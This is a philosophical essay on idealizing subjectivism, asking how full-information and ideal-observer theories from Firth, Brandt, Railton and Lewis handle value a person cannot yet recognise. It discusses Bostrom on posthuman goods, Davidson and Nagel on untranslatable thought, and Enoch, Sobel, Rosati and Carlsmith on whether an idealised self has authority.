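# Ideal reflection and value we cannot yet recognise

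## Ideal reflection and the embedded point of view

Ideal reflection means thinking about what to value under better conditions than usual: full information, clear reasoning and as much time as the matter needs. Since the eighteenth century, many moral philosophers have tied what a person should value to what that person, or some suitably placed judge, would value after such reflection. On this view, people can be wrong about value, but value still depends on what someone would care about. One difficulty is that nobody has finished reflecting, and people have to choose now, with the concepts and attachments they already have. They cannot yet recognise some of what they would come to value, and some of it does not exist yet.

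A man with no ear for Indian classical music may hear the long opening of a raga, before the drum comes in, as musicians tuning up. But a friend whose taste he shares in other things loves it and can explain at length why one performance is better than another, so the man suspects that the music is worth hearing and that the fault lies with him. His suspicion makes sense only if what he should value can differ from what he values now. The obvious way to investigate the difference is to ask, "What would I make of this if I understood it better?"

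Two invented cases show the kinds of error such a question can reveal. Alfred loves his new puppy and wants it to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that mischievous aliens built, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Cindy is an average utilitarian, which means she ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, and she acts accordingly. She has not noticed that in a world where everyone lives in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony raises the average and so counts, for her, as an improvement. If she worked through implications like this one, she would switch to increasing total well-being.

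Alfred has a settled aim but a false belief about what serves it, whereas reflection would change Cindy's aim itself. Most of what people hope for from ideal reflection resembles her case more than his, but her case is also more contentious. Total utilitarianism has embarrassing implications of its own, so a critic could grant that Cindy would switch to it and still deny that the switch would be an improvement.

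Reasoning like Cindy's is often described as a search for reflective equilibrium. John Rawls used this term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for the state people reach when their general principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together, after they have revised each in the light of the other. Suppose a man thinks it wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, thinks it permissible to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two. He cannot consistently keep all three opinions, so he has to work out which he is least prepared to defend. Because the method starts from judgements people already have, it tests their principles against what they actually believe, but someone whose only judgement about raga is that it is dull has very little to bring into balance.

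### Four formulas

In 1952, Roderick Firth defined ethical terms by the reactions of an imaginary judge. As quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, his definition says that to apply an ethical word to x means that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way", given certain conditions. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts to avoid circularity, since an observer who already knew what was right could not help to define it. He left out love and compassion because he thought that knowledge and disinterestedness already supply whatever makes them useful in a judge. Even so, he admitted that any plausible account of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

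In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced the observer's reactions with the actual person's own desires. He defined a desire as rational if it would "survive or be produced by careful cognitive psychotherapy" (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*). In this process, which doesn't require a therapist, the person repeatedly goes over the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, without pressure from anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced moods. Brandt then proposed that "rationally desired" could replace "good".

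Sennett objects that some desires persist whatever the person learns. An alcoholic who has lost his job and family may go on craving drink however vividly he pictures the facts, and his craving then counts as rational on Brandt's test. Brandt knew this and accepted it, at least for desires learned very firmly early in life. It is an uncomfortable result, and a similar one follows for missing desires. If no information would make the man like raga, then on Brandt's test he has no rational desire to hear it, whatever his friend can hear in it.

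Another difficulty is that learning changes people. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed counterpart has studied mathematics and knows the joy of proving difficult theorems. The counterpart may want a hard problem to work on, but that desire has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

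Peter Railton's remedy in *Moral Realism* (1986) was to treat the informed self as an adviser. He imagines an idealised version of an actual person, A. This version, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. A+ considers what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual condition. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest of A's that this procedure picks out. In a companion paper of the same year, which Shemmer quotes, Railton describes a person's good more briefly as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes of reasoning.

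In Railton's example, a miserable traveller named Lonnie craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. The desire for knowledge shows most clearly why we should ask what a fully informed A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ wants no more information because he already has all of it, but he might well want A to want more.

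David Lewis gave the most schematic version, first published in 1989. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) holds that a thing of the right category is a value exactly when "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it". He notes that this leaves open which attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. On the first question, he answers that to value something is to desire to desire it. By that standard, the man who finds raga dull but wishes he were drawn to it has already begun to value it, though not yet under ideal conditions, which for Lewis require imagining the thing as fully as one can.

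The results of ideal reflection depend heavily on how its conditions are specified. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith defines a right act as one the agent would desire to do after deliberating by the principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. His sample principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, relieving it is to that extent desirable. If no such principle is valid, then on Smith's account every judgement that some act is right is strictly false. Smith thus builds much of the moral content into the word "ideal", which Brandt tried hard to avoid.

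Critics have doubted that a fully informed self is coherent, or that it would have any authority over the actual self. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

### Detecting value and making it

Each formula links value to what someone would favour under good conditions. The link could hold for either of two reasons. On the detecting reading, a thing's value doesn't depend on anyone favouring it, and good conditions make a person reliable at detecting that value. On the making reading, the thing is valuable because someone would favour it under those conditions, so there is no prior fact about its value for them to get right.

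Idealizing subjectivism applies the making reading person by person. It holds that a thing is valuable relative to an agent if, only if and because the agent's idealised self would favour it. Without the word "because", a philosopher who believes in values independent of all minds could accept this claim, on the ground that a fully informed person would know about those values too.

The same ambiguity appears in older theories. John Stuart Mill held that the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes a "democratic" interpretation, on which the informed majority's choice makes a pleasure higher, from an "elite" one, on which experience enables the majority to recognise that it already was. The chapter finds the same two interpretations of Brandt's test. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer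 Theories*, explicitly takes ideal observer theory to hold that the observer's attitudes make actions right.

David Enoch uses the example of a watch to argue that the making reading, on which ideal reflection makes things valuable, undercuts itself. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out his argument. People charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, they wouldn't have this reason to charge it. Enoch argues that philosophers who improve the judge's information similarly seem to assume an independent truth for the judge to track.

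Sobel replies that the improvements have another purpose, to give the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Cleansing the palate between flavours makes sense in a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, even if only the person's own liking makes a flavour the favourite. The reply works well for ice cream and raga, but less well for Cindy, who needs an argument more than she needs experience of the options.

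Railton's theory does not fit neatly on either side. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make it true that clear fluids are good for him, Railton writes, and the wants of Lonnie-Plus merely reflect those facts. He compares a physicist with ideal information who puts the probability of some radioactive decay at one fifth. The physicist's estimate does not explain why the chance is one fifth. To that extent A+ is a detector, but what he detects is largely A's own makeup, and Railton insists that this value exists only because humans do. Lewis's theory is more openly subjective, since it analyses value in terms of attitudes, although Lewis denies that whatever people happen to think about value is true. He also denies that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but concedes that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that they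 would.

The two readings differ on what a person can be wrong about. If Cindy would stand by her switch after ideal reflection, that settles the matter on the making reading, but on the detecting reading she may have exchanged one error for another. For the man and his raga, the difference is smaller than it looks. His friend's enthusiasm is evidence of merit in the music on the detecting reading and of what he would come to favour on the making reading, but either way he does not yet know the answer.

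### Judging from the inside

He must judge his values from inside his own time, concepts, abilities and attachments. Everyone is in this position, which can be called the embedded point of view. None of the four formulas lets anyone escape it, and Kawall stresses that an ideal observer theory is an account of what rightness is, not an instruction to imitate the observer when deciding what to do.

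Kawall is optimistic that people can predict an ideal observer's reactions without being omniscient, just as they can predict a bat's reactions without being able to echolocate. They can safely expect such an observer to condemn torture, for example. They can also take guidance from the commitments of moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement. This is persuasive for familiar questions, but it helps much less with values that nobody, exemplars included, has yet noticed.

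Trial and error also helps people recognise their interests, up to a point. In Railton's story, Lonnie happens to drink a bottle of 7-Up, feels better, and over several trips comes to like clear drinks when ill, without learning why they work. This feedback becomes less reliable as the link between an interest and its effects becomes less direct. Railton thinks it quite common for people to live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

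An agent can fail to recognise value for at least four reasons. The agent may lack facts, as Lonnie does, and in his case being told by a doctor would be enough. The agent may also lack acquaintance with the thing itself. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Tasting a slice would help this person recognise its value, while a chemical analysis of the fruit would not help much.

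A person may also lack the ability to appreciate something valuable. Shemmer mentions fine wine, which only a palate with long training can fully enjoy. Similarly, the labourer could read a proof every evening and get no joy from it. It is harder to say whether some value lies beyond any ability a human could acquire. The man with the raga cannot easily tell whether he needs two more concerts or ten years of study, or whether his friend is mistaken about the music.

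Finally, the valued thing may not exist yet, as cinema did not in 1850. Railton's account can partly handle such cases because it ties what is good for a person at a given time to facts about the person at that time, and a Londoner of 1850 presumably already had the eyesight and the appetite for stories needed to enjoy films. Fewer such facts are available when a practice has to form its own audience. Before the raga tradition existed, there were no performances and no listeners with the trained expectations that make a performance worth following.

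An agent in this position faces three questions. How can it reason about value it cannot yet recognise or describe well enough to weigh against anything else? How can it expect moral progress (changes that improve moral belief or practice), or new projects worth years of someone's effort, if it cannot name them? And when other people assure it that a development it does not understand is profound, can it tell whether the development is nonsense?

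## Whether something can be valuable beyond our understanding

Reasoning about value that one cannot yet recognise has a point only if such value can exist. Philosophers who believe that values are independent of all minds can readily accept that it does, since on their view something can be good even if no human could understand it. This is harder to explain for theories that tie a person's values to that person's own attitudes. If no amount of training could give the man who finds raga dull the ear and memory to appreciate it, it is unclear how the music could be a value for him.

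In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) argues that something could be valuable beyond our understanding. Transhumanists think people should use technology to extend human capacities, and they hope humans will eventually become posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than ours. Bostrom conjectures that some posthuman lives contain greater values than we can now understand. This seems to conflict with the idea that our values depend on our own dispositions, but he argues that the two are compatible.

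### Bostrom's argument

With its steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A thing is one of your values exactly when you would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thought about it.
2. Humans lack the senses or the intellect for perfect acquaintance with some forms of posthuman life, or for thinking clearly enough about them.
3. If we had that acquaintance and clarity, we would want to want some of those forms of life.
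4. So some things are values for us now, because of dispositions we have now, although we cannot now appreciate them.

Bostrom says "may" at each point, so he concludes that such values may exist. That is enough for his purpose of showing that people who explore posthuman life need not give up their current values, since the values they find there may already be theirs.

He takes the definition of value from David Lewis, on which something can be a value without our understanding it, but only if we are disposed to value it. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) quotes Lewis as asking anyone who disagrees for a detailed story about how some specific thing could be a value that we are not disposed to value. She suggests that theology can supply one. But we could hardly describe in detail a value wholly beyond human understanding, so the lack of a story is weak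 evidence that no such value exists.

Someone who rejects Lewis's definition can still believe in posthuman goods, and more easily, because those goods would not have to depend on human dispositions. But Bostrom could then no longer use his reply to people who say that those goods belong to somebody else.

Bostrom supports the claim that we lack the necessary faculties with an analogy to chimpanzees. They are not intelligent enough to understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and complicated societies, and we may be equally unable to understand what it is like to be posthuman. He pictures the possible ways of living as nested regions, with a small one open to animals, a larger one open to humans and a much larger one open to posthumans. He thinks it is not far-fetched that parts of the posthuman region are extremely valuable. Our senses are also not the only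 possible ones, since some animals have sonar and others can sense magnetic fields.

The barrier he has in mind is a practical one, our lack of brainpower. He does not suppose that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence of our language could express. He compares their concerns to a 200-dimensional sphere, which no human can visualise, or to the contents of the Library of Congress, which no human can read through with perfect recall. Put this way, the claim is hard to deny. Even in ordinary music, a listener who cannot remember a phrase for half an hour will miss its return.

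The chimpanzee analogy is less helpful on the question of value. Chimpanzees cannot appreciate philosophy, but few people would conclude that philosophy is already a value for them and that a chimpanzee eating figs is missing something that matters by its own standards. Bostrom needs to conclude that posthuman goods are already values for humans. He therefore has to explain why humans' relation to posthuman goods differs from chimpanzees' relation to human goods.

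### Whose dispositions?

The explanation would have to show that a being with the faculties we lack still expresses our dispositions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. A steel cup would also break if someone first turned it into glass and then dropped it, but that does not make the cup fragile. A test of a disposition has to leave that disposition in place. If acquainting a person with something also replaces the part of them that wants things, the result reveals little about what they were disposed to want.

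Some enhancements pass this test. A woman who loves landscapes might gain the ability to see infrared light and find the desert at dusk more beautiful than ever. The new sense lets her see the desert this way, but she values the sight because she already loved landscapes, so it is natural to say that she was disposed to value it all along. The person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it is in a similar position.

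But Bostrom also mentions sensibilities, such as a sense of humour, and sees no reason to think that humans have all the possible ones. A new sensibility acquaints someone with an object and also gives them new likings. If surgeons gave a humourless man a sense of humour, he would start to enjoy jokes, but it is hard to say whether the surgeons had uncovered a disposition he already had or installed a new one.

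In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith applies this worry to extreme cases by asking what an ant, a dog or a rock would value if it had full information. We can imagine building a rock up into a godlike mind, but all of that mind's attitudes would come from what we added. An ant gives us slightly more to build on, and a dog has affections, fears and pains. Even so, Carlsmith asks if someone deciding whether to euthanise a dog called Fido should consult the nearest "galaxy-brained former-Fido". He finds it strange to give such a being much authority over what Fido values, and he asks what, if anything, makes humans different. He admits that his doubt is more a hazy sense than a precise objection.

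Carlsmith explains why we cannot solve this problem by enlarging the human mind while holding its values fixed. That would work for an imaginary robot whose programmers had written "maximize paperclips" in a dedicated slot, because they could add knowledge and check that the slot still held the same instruction. Humans have no such slot, because our beliefs, habits and desires are jumbled together. Idealizing subjectivism relies on the idealisation procedure to determine what values they amount to, so we have no prior list of values against which to check the enlarged mind.

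Lewis's formula concerns what a creature would want to want, which suggests one difference between us and Fido. A dog probably has no wants about its own wants, whereas people often wish they cared about something that doesn't interest them now. A man who wishes he could enjoy raga already favours the change that would let him enjoy it. But his wish covers only changes he has some idea of, so it falls far short of a wish to enjoy whatever a godlike mind would enjoy.

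Another possible difference is that a human could take part in the change step by step. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) tells a story in which you first concentrate better and notice layers of structure in music that you used to miss. By your 170th birthday, you have invented new art forms and speak a descendant of English that can express thoughts no present human could have. The music you listen to is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Bostrom concedes that our ability to imagine posthuman life trails off beyond this point.

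The early steps are attractive because they appeal to tastes readers already have, and the person at each stage may well welcome the next stage. But somebody could enhance Fido just as gradually. Gradual change might make the final being a continuation of Fido, but it wouldn't show that the being's tastes had been Fido's values from the start.

Bostrom also considers whether a posthuman could be the same person as the human it came from. He thinks that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them, as long as most of the person's important memories, activities and feelings survive. Carlsmith's rock loses nothing when it acquires a mind, but it does not meet this condition because it had no concerns that could survive the change and guide what came next.

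Even the early steps of Bostrom's story involve losses. You stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends who discuss things that now seem more significant. Bostrom says that your life has improved by any reasonable criteria. However, *Enhancement and the conservative bias* (Davies, 2016) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks we should avoid some radical enhancements because they would alienate us from our current sources of value, even if they gave us new and objectively better ones. Bostrom's argument answers part of this objection, since gaining the new goods is no betrayal if we already valued them, but it does not show that we would keep the old goods.

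At the start of the same paper, Bostrom quotes George Berkeley, who thought that anyone who knew what it was to be an angel for one hour would loathe returning to this world, even to its brightest throne. Such a person would in one respect be a better witness than a permanent angel, because they would feel that loathing as a human again. But they could remember only as much of the hour as a human mind can hold.

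Bostrom's argument therefore holds only in some cases. Something can be a value for people who cannot appreciate it if they lack only a sense, a longer memory or better reasoning, and if, once they had what they lacked, they would value it because of concerns they already have. The case for calling such values ours weakens as they depend more on new concerns.

### Thought that nobody could interpret

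Bostrom allows that human sentences might be able to express posthuman concepts. We can try to imagine a stranger case, a community whose way of thinking and valuing lies so far outside our concepts that we could interpret none of it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we cannot make sense of such a community.

A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that a person, culture or period uses to organise experience. Davidson identifies a scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes would differ completely if nobody could translate any significant range of sentences from one into the other.

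One quick argument against this possibility is that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. Davidson agrees, but he does not want this to be true by definition, so he looks for an independent argument. He begins with the claim that to treat noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. It seems unlikely that we could do so without translating the speaker's words.

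Davidson then considers whether an alien scheme could count as a scheme because it fits reality or experience, even though we could not translate it. He argues that fitting all the possible evidence amounts to nothing more than being true, so the alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". To assess this, he uses a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. A satisfactory theory for a language must imply, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p translates s into the language of the theory. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thinks this condition captures our best intuition about truth and concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

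Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently from total ones. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a passing ketch and says, "Look at that handsome yawl," he may just use the word "yawl" differently from you, since he has probably not misjudged the position of its masts. You can reach this conclusion only because you already assume that most of his beliefs are true. Davidson generalises that to understand other people at all, we must count them right in most matters. He concludes that we could never have grounds for deciding that their concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours.

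In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel rejects the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive, which he attributes to Davidson among others. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs the dispute. Nagel considers people who never develop past a mental age of nine and so never grasp some truths that other adults do. He then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to those people, and who might be able to conceive of things that we cannot.

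It isn't clear that extra time would remove such limits. Nagel remarks that nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. A questioner in AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand* replies that nine-year-olds are very smart and may lack only time and information. With unlimited time, a nine-year-old mind might indeed check a derivation line by line, but a person can check every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

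Nagel's example does not refute Davidson's claim about total failure. The people he describes can talk with other adults about food, the weather and each other. Their failure to understand is partial and runs in only one direction, a possibility that Davidson sets aside in a parenthesis. Walker, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, thinks that this omission matters. An adult can translate everything a five-year-old says, but the child's language lacks the resources for some of what the adult says, and we might be in the child's position relative to more intelligent beings. Walker concludes that Davidson's argument is incomplete, but does not call it wrong.

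Edward also finds a gap in Nagel's case, which explains why it is natural to believe that some things are beyond us but never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. He argues, too, that the two positions are compatible. He imagines a child watching a game of chess in which a player resigns. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate this on the board. The child knows the rules and has every concept in the explanation, but cannot follow it, and tests suggest that the child never will.

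Similarly, everything that superior beings say might be translatable into English even if no human could understand the translation. Davidson could then accept that some truths are permanently beyond our understanding while denying that any are untranslatable. This fits Bostrom's view that the barrier may be a lack of brainpower rather than words.

Davidson makes a good case that we could have no grounds for attributing thought to creatures we could not interpret at all. He is less convincing when he uses Tarski to limit what could be true. Tarski's condition applies to the theories of truth that we can state, and our inability to state one for some language does not obviously prevent its speakers from saying true things.

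Nagel's example shows that a truth can be out of reach for some minds and still be true. He also claims that we have a meaningful general idea of "all the things humans are constitutionally incapable of ever conceiving" (quoted in Sonia Sedivy's chapter on Nagel). The example makes this claim plausible but does not prove it. Jerry Fodor, whom Walker quotes, observes that nobody would be impressed by an a priori proof that spiders must be able to reach the true science.

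### Value and evidence of value

Even if some facts lie beyond human thought, it does not follow that some values do. Nagel is a realist about both, but he treats them differently. In a passage that Sedivy quotes, he says that claims about our reasons for action can be true or false independently of how things appear to us. He explains that he has in mind "possible steps in the development of human motivation" that would improve our lives, whether or not we ever take them, rather than extra properties in the world. On this account, people may never recognise a value, but human motivation must still be able to develop towards it. Nagel's inconceivable facts therefore lend little support to the idea of a value for us that no development of human motivation could reach.

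Davidson's argument applies more directly, because it covers desires and intentions as well as beliefs. Suppose we wanted to know whether an enlarged being valued something or merely had a compulsion to pursue it. We would need to know a good deal about its other wants and beliefs, and we could learn these only by interpreting what it said and did. If we could interpret none of it, we would have no evidence that the being valued anything.

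Such a being might still value things. Under Lewis's definition, those things could even be values for us if the being's responses still expressed our dispositions. The definition depends on what we would want to want under certain conditions, regardless of what we can tell about it now. So something could be valuable without our understanding it at all, though we may need to understand it in part before we can have evidence of its value.

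When a gap in our understanding is small, our understanding of the things around it can give us evidence about what we are missing. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of failures of translation when they are local enough, because the successful translation around them provides the background. The child at the chessboard cannot follow the winning line but understands what winning is, and can notice that players who talk this way tend to win. Likewise, the man who is bored by raga shares his friend's taste in other music and can follow much of what his friend says about a performance, so he too has evidence about something he does not grasp.

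Bostrom sometimes argues from the mere possibility of value. He suggests that Beethoven and Goethe might have reached unimagined levels of maturity if they had stayed healthy until today. Since we cannot rule this out, he says, there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human sphere, and so a reason to go and look. But we cannot rule out something dreadful there either, and Bostrom accepts in his later paper that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The example is persuasive because we know what Beethoven achieved and can see how he was developing. Any activity we could not interpret might also be valuable, so that possibility alone gives us no reason to choose one such activity over another.

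Bostrom's 170-year-old might assure us that the life of a still more enhanced friend is wonderful, but we learn something from this only if we know what she means by "wonderful", and we can judge that only from the rest of what she says and does. A chain of enhanced people, each vouching for the next, raises the same doubt as a chain of translators that Davidson describes. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. If a Saturnian told us that they were, we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

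## Which idealised self has authority, and whether they agree

The man who is bored by raga might become one person after ten years of lessons in Varanasi and a rather different one after ten years in a monastery that forbids music. Each would know things the other did not. If they disagreed about what he should value now, he would need to know which to listen to, and why either should have a say in his life.

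Most full-information theories avoid this question by imagining a single self who knows everything that both of them know. Critics have doubted both that such a self is possible and that its opinions would matter to him if it existed.

### The fully informed self

David Sobel defended idealisation against Enoch, but he had earlier called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He starts from the claim that nobody can learn everything about some lives from a description, so a fully informed self would have to live them.

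*Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern, outlines the two ways Sobel thinks this might happen. A "serial" agent lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, but the earlier lives then affect how it experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses cannot find out what a particular kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. An "amnesia" agent forgets each life before beginning the next, so it experiences each one fresh, but it also judges each one from inside that life. It might rank solitude above parenthood after living as a hermit, and do the reverse after living as a parent. The same person's informed selves would then disagree, and none of them could settle the disagreement.

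Connie Rosati makes a related objection, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her work. When you choose whether to spend your life attending closely to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them, you are also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves your tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character to suit each one, and Rosati doubts that it would still have a settled personality on which to base a preference between them.

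Norlin replies that Rosati has raised difficult problems without showing that such an adviser is impossible. He also suggests lowering the standard from knowing everything about one's options to knowing everything one is capable of knowing, which he thinks Rosati might accept. Gwern makes a similar objection to Sobel, whose argument assumes that the adviser must never make a mistake. People compare lives every day on poor information, and a fallible adviser could still do much better.

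This is a good reply if the adviser detects value, since an imperfect detector can still be useful. It is more awkward if the adviser's preference is what makes a life good. The adviser can then be wrong about what the life would be like but not about how good it is, and someone has to decide how much ignorance about the life is acceptable.

Rosati's other objection is that even a coherent adviser might have no standing with the actual person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to know how much this hurts them. But the woman herself may lack empathy and so may not care what her adviser wants, any more than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like some.

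Railton's adviser is meant to avoid this problem by considering what the actual person should want in her own circumstances. But Shemmer points out that nothing in Railton's account makes the adviser kind. If it wants leisure for itself and hard work for its actual counterpart, it may have a perverse wish to see that counterpart suffer. Railton cannot stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what he is trying to define.

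Rosati's objection relies on the principle that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) rejects all five of her arguments for this principle. Beaulieu (1997) responds to the objection by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among her motives, so that a fully informed self can take them into account even when they conflict with her other desires.

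I think the best reply is Rosati's own concession, though it limits what the adviser can do. As Shemmer reports, she allows that the adviser can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a wider view. The man who wonders what he is missing in raga has such a concern, so an informed self's opinion of the music answers a question he has asked, but the blunt woman may not have asked any question.

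In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker gives a different argument that no adviser could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. People deliberate about what to do while the matter is still open for them, but an omniscient being already knows everything it will ever do, so Baker concludes that it could never rationally deliberate.

Ordinary foreknowledge does not have this effect. A man may know he will mow the lawn because he has just decided to. He may also know from long experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, yet still think about whether to finish it, since this time he might find the resolve. Baker's argument concerns someone who is certain of what she will do on grounds that don't depend on her deciding, such as complete knowledge of her brain and the laws that govern it.

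One objection is that this repeats the fatalist's mistake of inferring that an act is inevitable from the fact that it will happen. Baker replies that the inference holds for an omniscient agent. Let p be the statement that she performs a certain act, and let □p mean that nothing in her power from now on could prevent it. His derivation runs:

1. If p is true, she is certain of p, and certain that p will come about through her own decision.
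2. She cannot give up these certainties by an act of will.
3. While she has them, she cannot coherently decide to do something else.
4. So she cannot decide to do anything else, and only luck could bring about an alternative.
5. Since p is true, luck does not bring one about. Hence p → □p.

Defenders of ideal agents could answer that a perfect agent does not need to deliberate. Railton has argued that rational action depends mostly on unreflective dispositions, with conscious reasoning as a failsafe, and someone who never goes wrong does not need a failsafe. Baker thinks Michael Smith cannot give this answer, because Smith explains all reasons for action by what survives informed critical reflection. But Baker accepts that his argument may not apply to a theory like Brandt's, which depends only on which desires survive full information, and he leaves open whether it affects Railton's account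 of a person's good.

I think Railton's account can survive this objection. The account depends on what A+ wants for A, and wanting something does not require an open question about what to do. For example, a football supporter who already knows the result of a recorded match can still want her team to have won.

Smith's defenders could also settle for an agent with just enough ignorance to leave room for deliberation. They would then have to say how to trade knowledge against the ability to correct oneself, and Baker knows of no argument that any one trade-off is best.

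### Why idealise at all?

These repairs all adjust the idealisation, whereas David Enoch asks what could justify idealising at all. He presents subjectivists with a dilemma, which Sobel sets out. They could say that a person's actual desires determine what is good for her, which is a natural view for a subjectivist but gives bad results. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Appealing to informed desires gives better results, but if that is their only reason for doing so, subjectivists seem to be adjusting their theory to fit answers they already believe on other grounds.

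Defenders of idealisation might point out that we already trust people's desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch thinks this counts against them, because the best explanation is that we assume there are truths about value that don't depend on our desires, and that informed people are more likely to find them. He concedes that a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary, confused idea of value is in a better position.

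Sobel's best answer is that a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing as it is. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, and that marriage isn't available to her. Subjectivists, who think that wanting a thing makes it good, therefore have a reason within their own view to look at desires formed with an accurate idea of their object. Sobel adds that full information would be a strange way to rig the results, since nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

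Sobel's answer justifies giving people an accurate idea of their options, but not making them calmer, more consistent, more impartial or much more intelligent. Many theories also make some of these changes, which need a separate defence, as does the order in which they happen.

### Choosing the procedure

An idealisation procedure has to exclude some changes. A blow to the head or a rewiring of the brain could make eating bricks almost anyone's main goal in life, but nobody would conclude that eating bricks had been valuable to that person all along. *On the limits of idealized values* gives a harder example. An altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. She may now regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling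 way to live.

If a person's values depend on whether her idealised self reads the novel, she cannot use those values to work out whether it does. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing an idealisation procedure: by her actual attitudes, by her idealised attitudes, or without reference to her attitudes.

Full information is his most promising candidate for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it. Once she has full information, she has nothing more to learn about the world, so she has no reason to delay a decision until she knows more. On this approach, the altruist's idealised self reads every book, including the novel.

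But the order in which she learns things may matter. In Carlsmith's example from ordinary life, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into crypto, and soon you have moved to Delaware with her and are reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. If such effects persist under ideal conditions, the altruist might become an egoist if she reads the novel first and remain an altruist if she reads it last. Full information also may not resolve conflicts among the things she values for their own sake. If she cannot work out which of them to give up from what she now knows about the world, it is unclear why she could if she knew everything about it.

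Philosophers can narrow the results by adding requirements such as empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood, but each addition brings in a value judgement. Requiring a calm mood, for example, assumes that what a person wants when calm deserves more trust than what she wants when agitated. Reflective equilibrium raises the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases. We could borrow the balance that works in physics and mathematics, where we can check the answers, but Carlsmith asks why we should. If simple theories do well in science because the truth there is often simple, that is no reason to favour them in a field where, on the making reading, no prior truth exists.

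Perhaps the person should choose the procedure herself. This suits the spirit of subjectivism, and the altruist could presumably choose a procedure that doesn't involve reading the novel. However, people have conflicting attitudes to procedures too. Telling someone to resolve that conflict by her preferred procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to vote on the question by the best method. Her choice of procedure might also change from day to day, depending on the weather or what she had eaten for breakfast.

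It is also unclear why attitudes to procedures should take priority over all others. Harriet sadistically wants a co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't. Most of us would side with the wish, but Harriet has both attitudes, and a subjectivist needs to explain why the one about her own desires should take priority.

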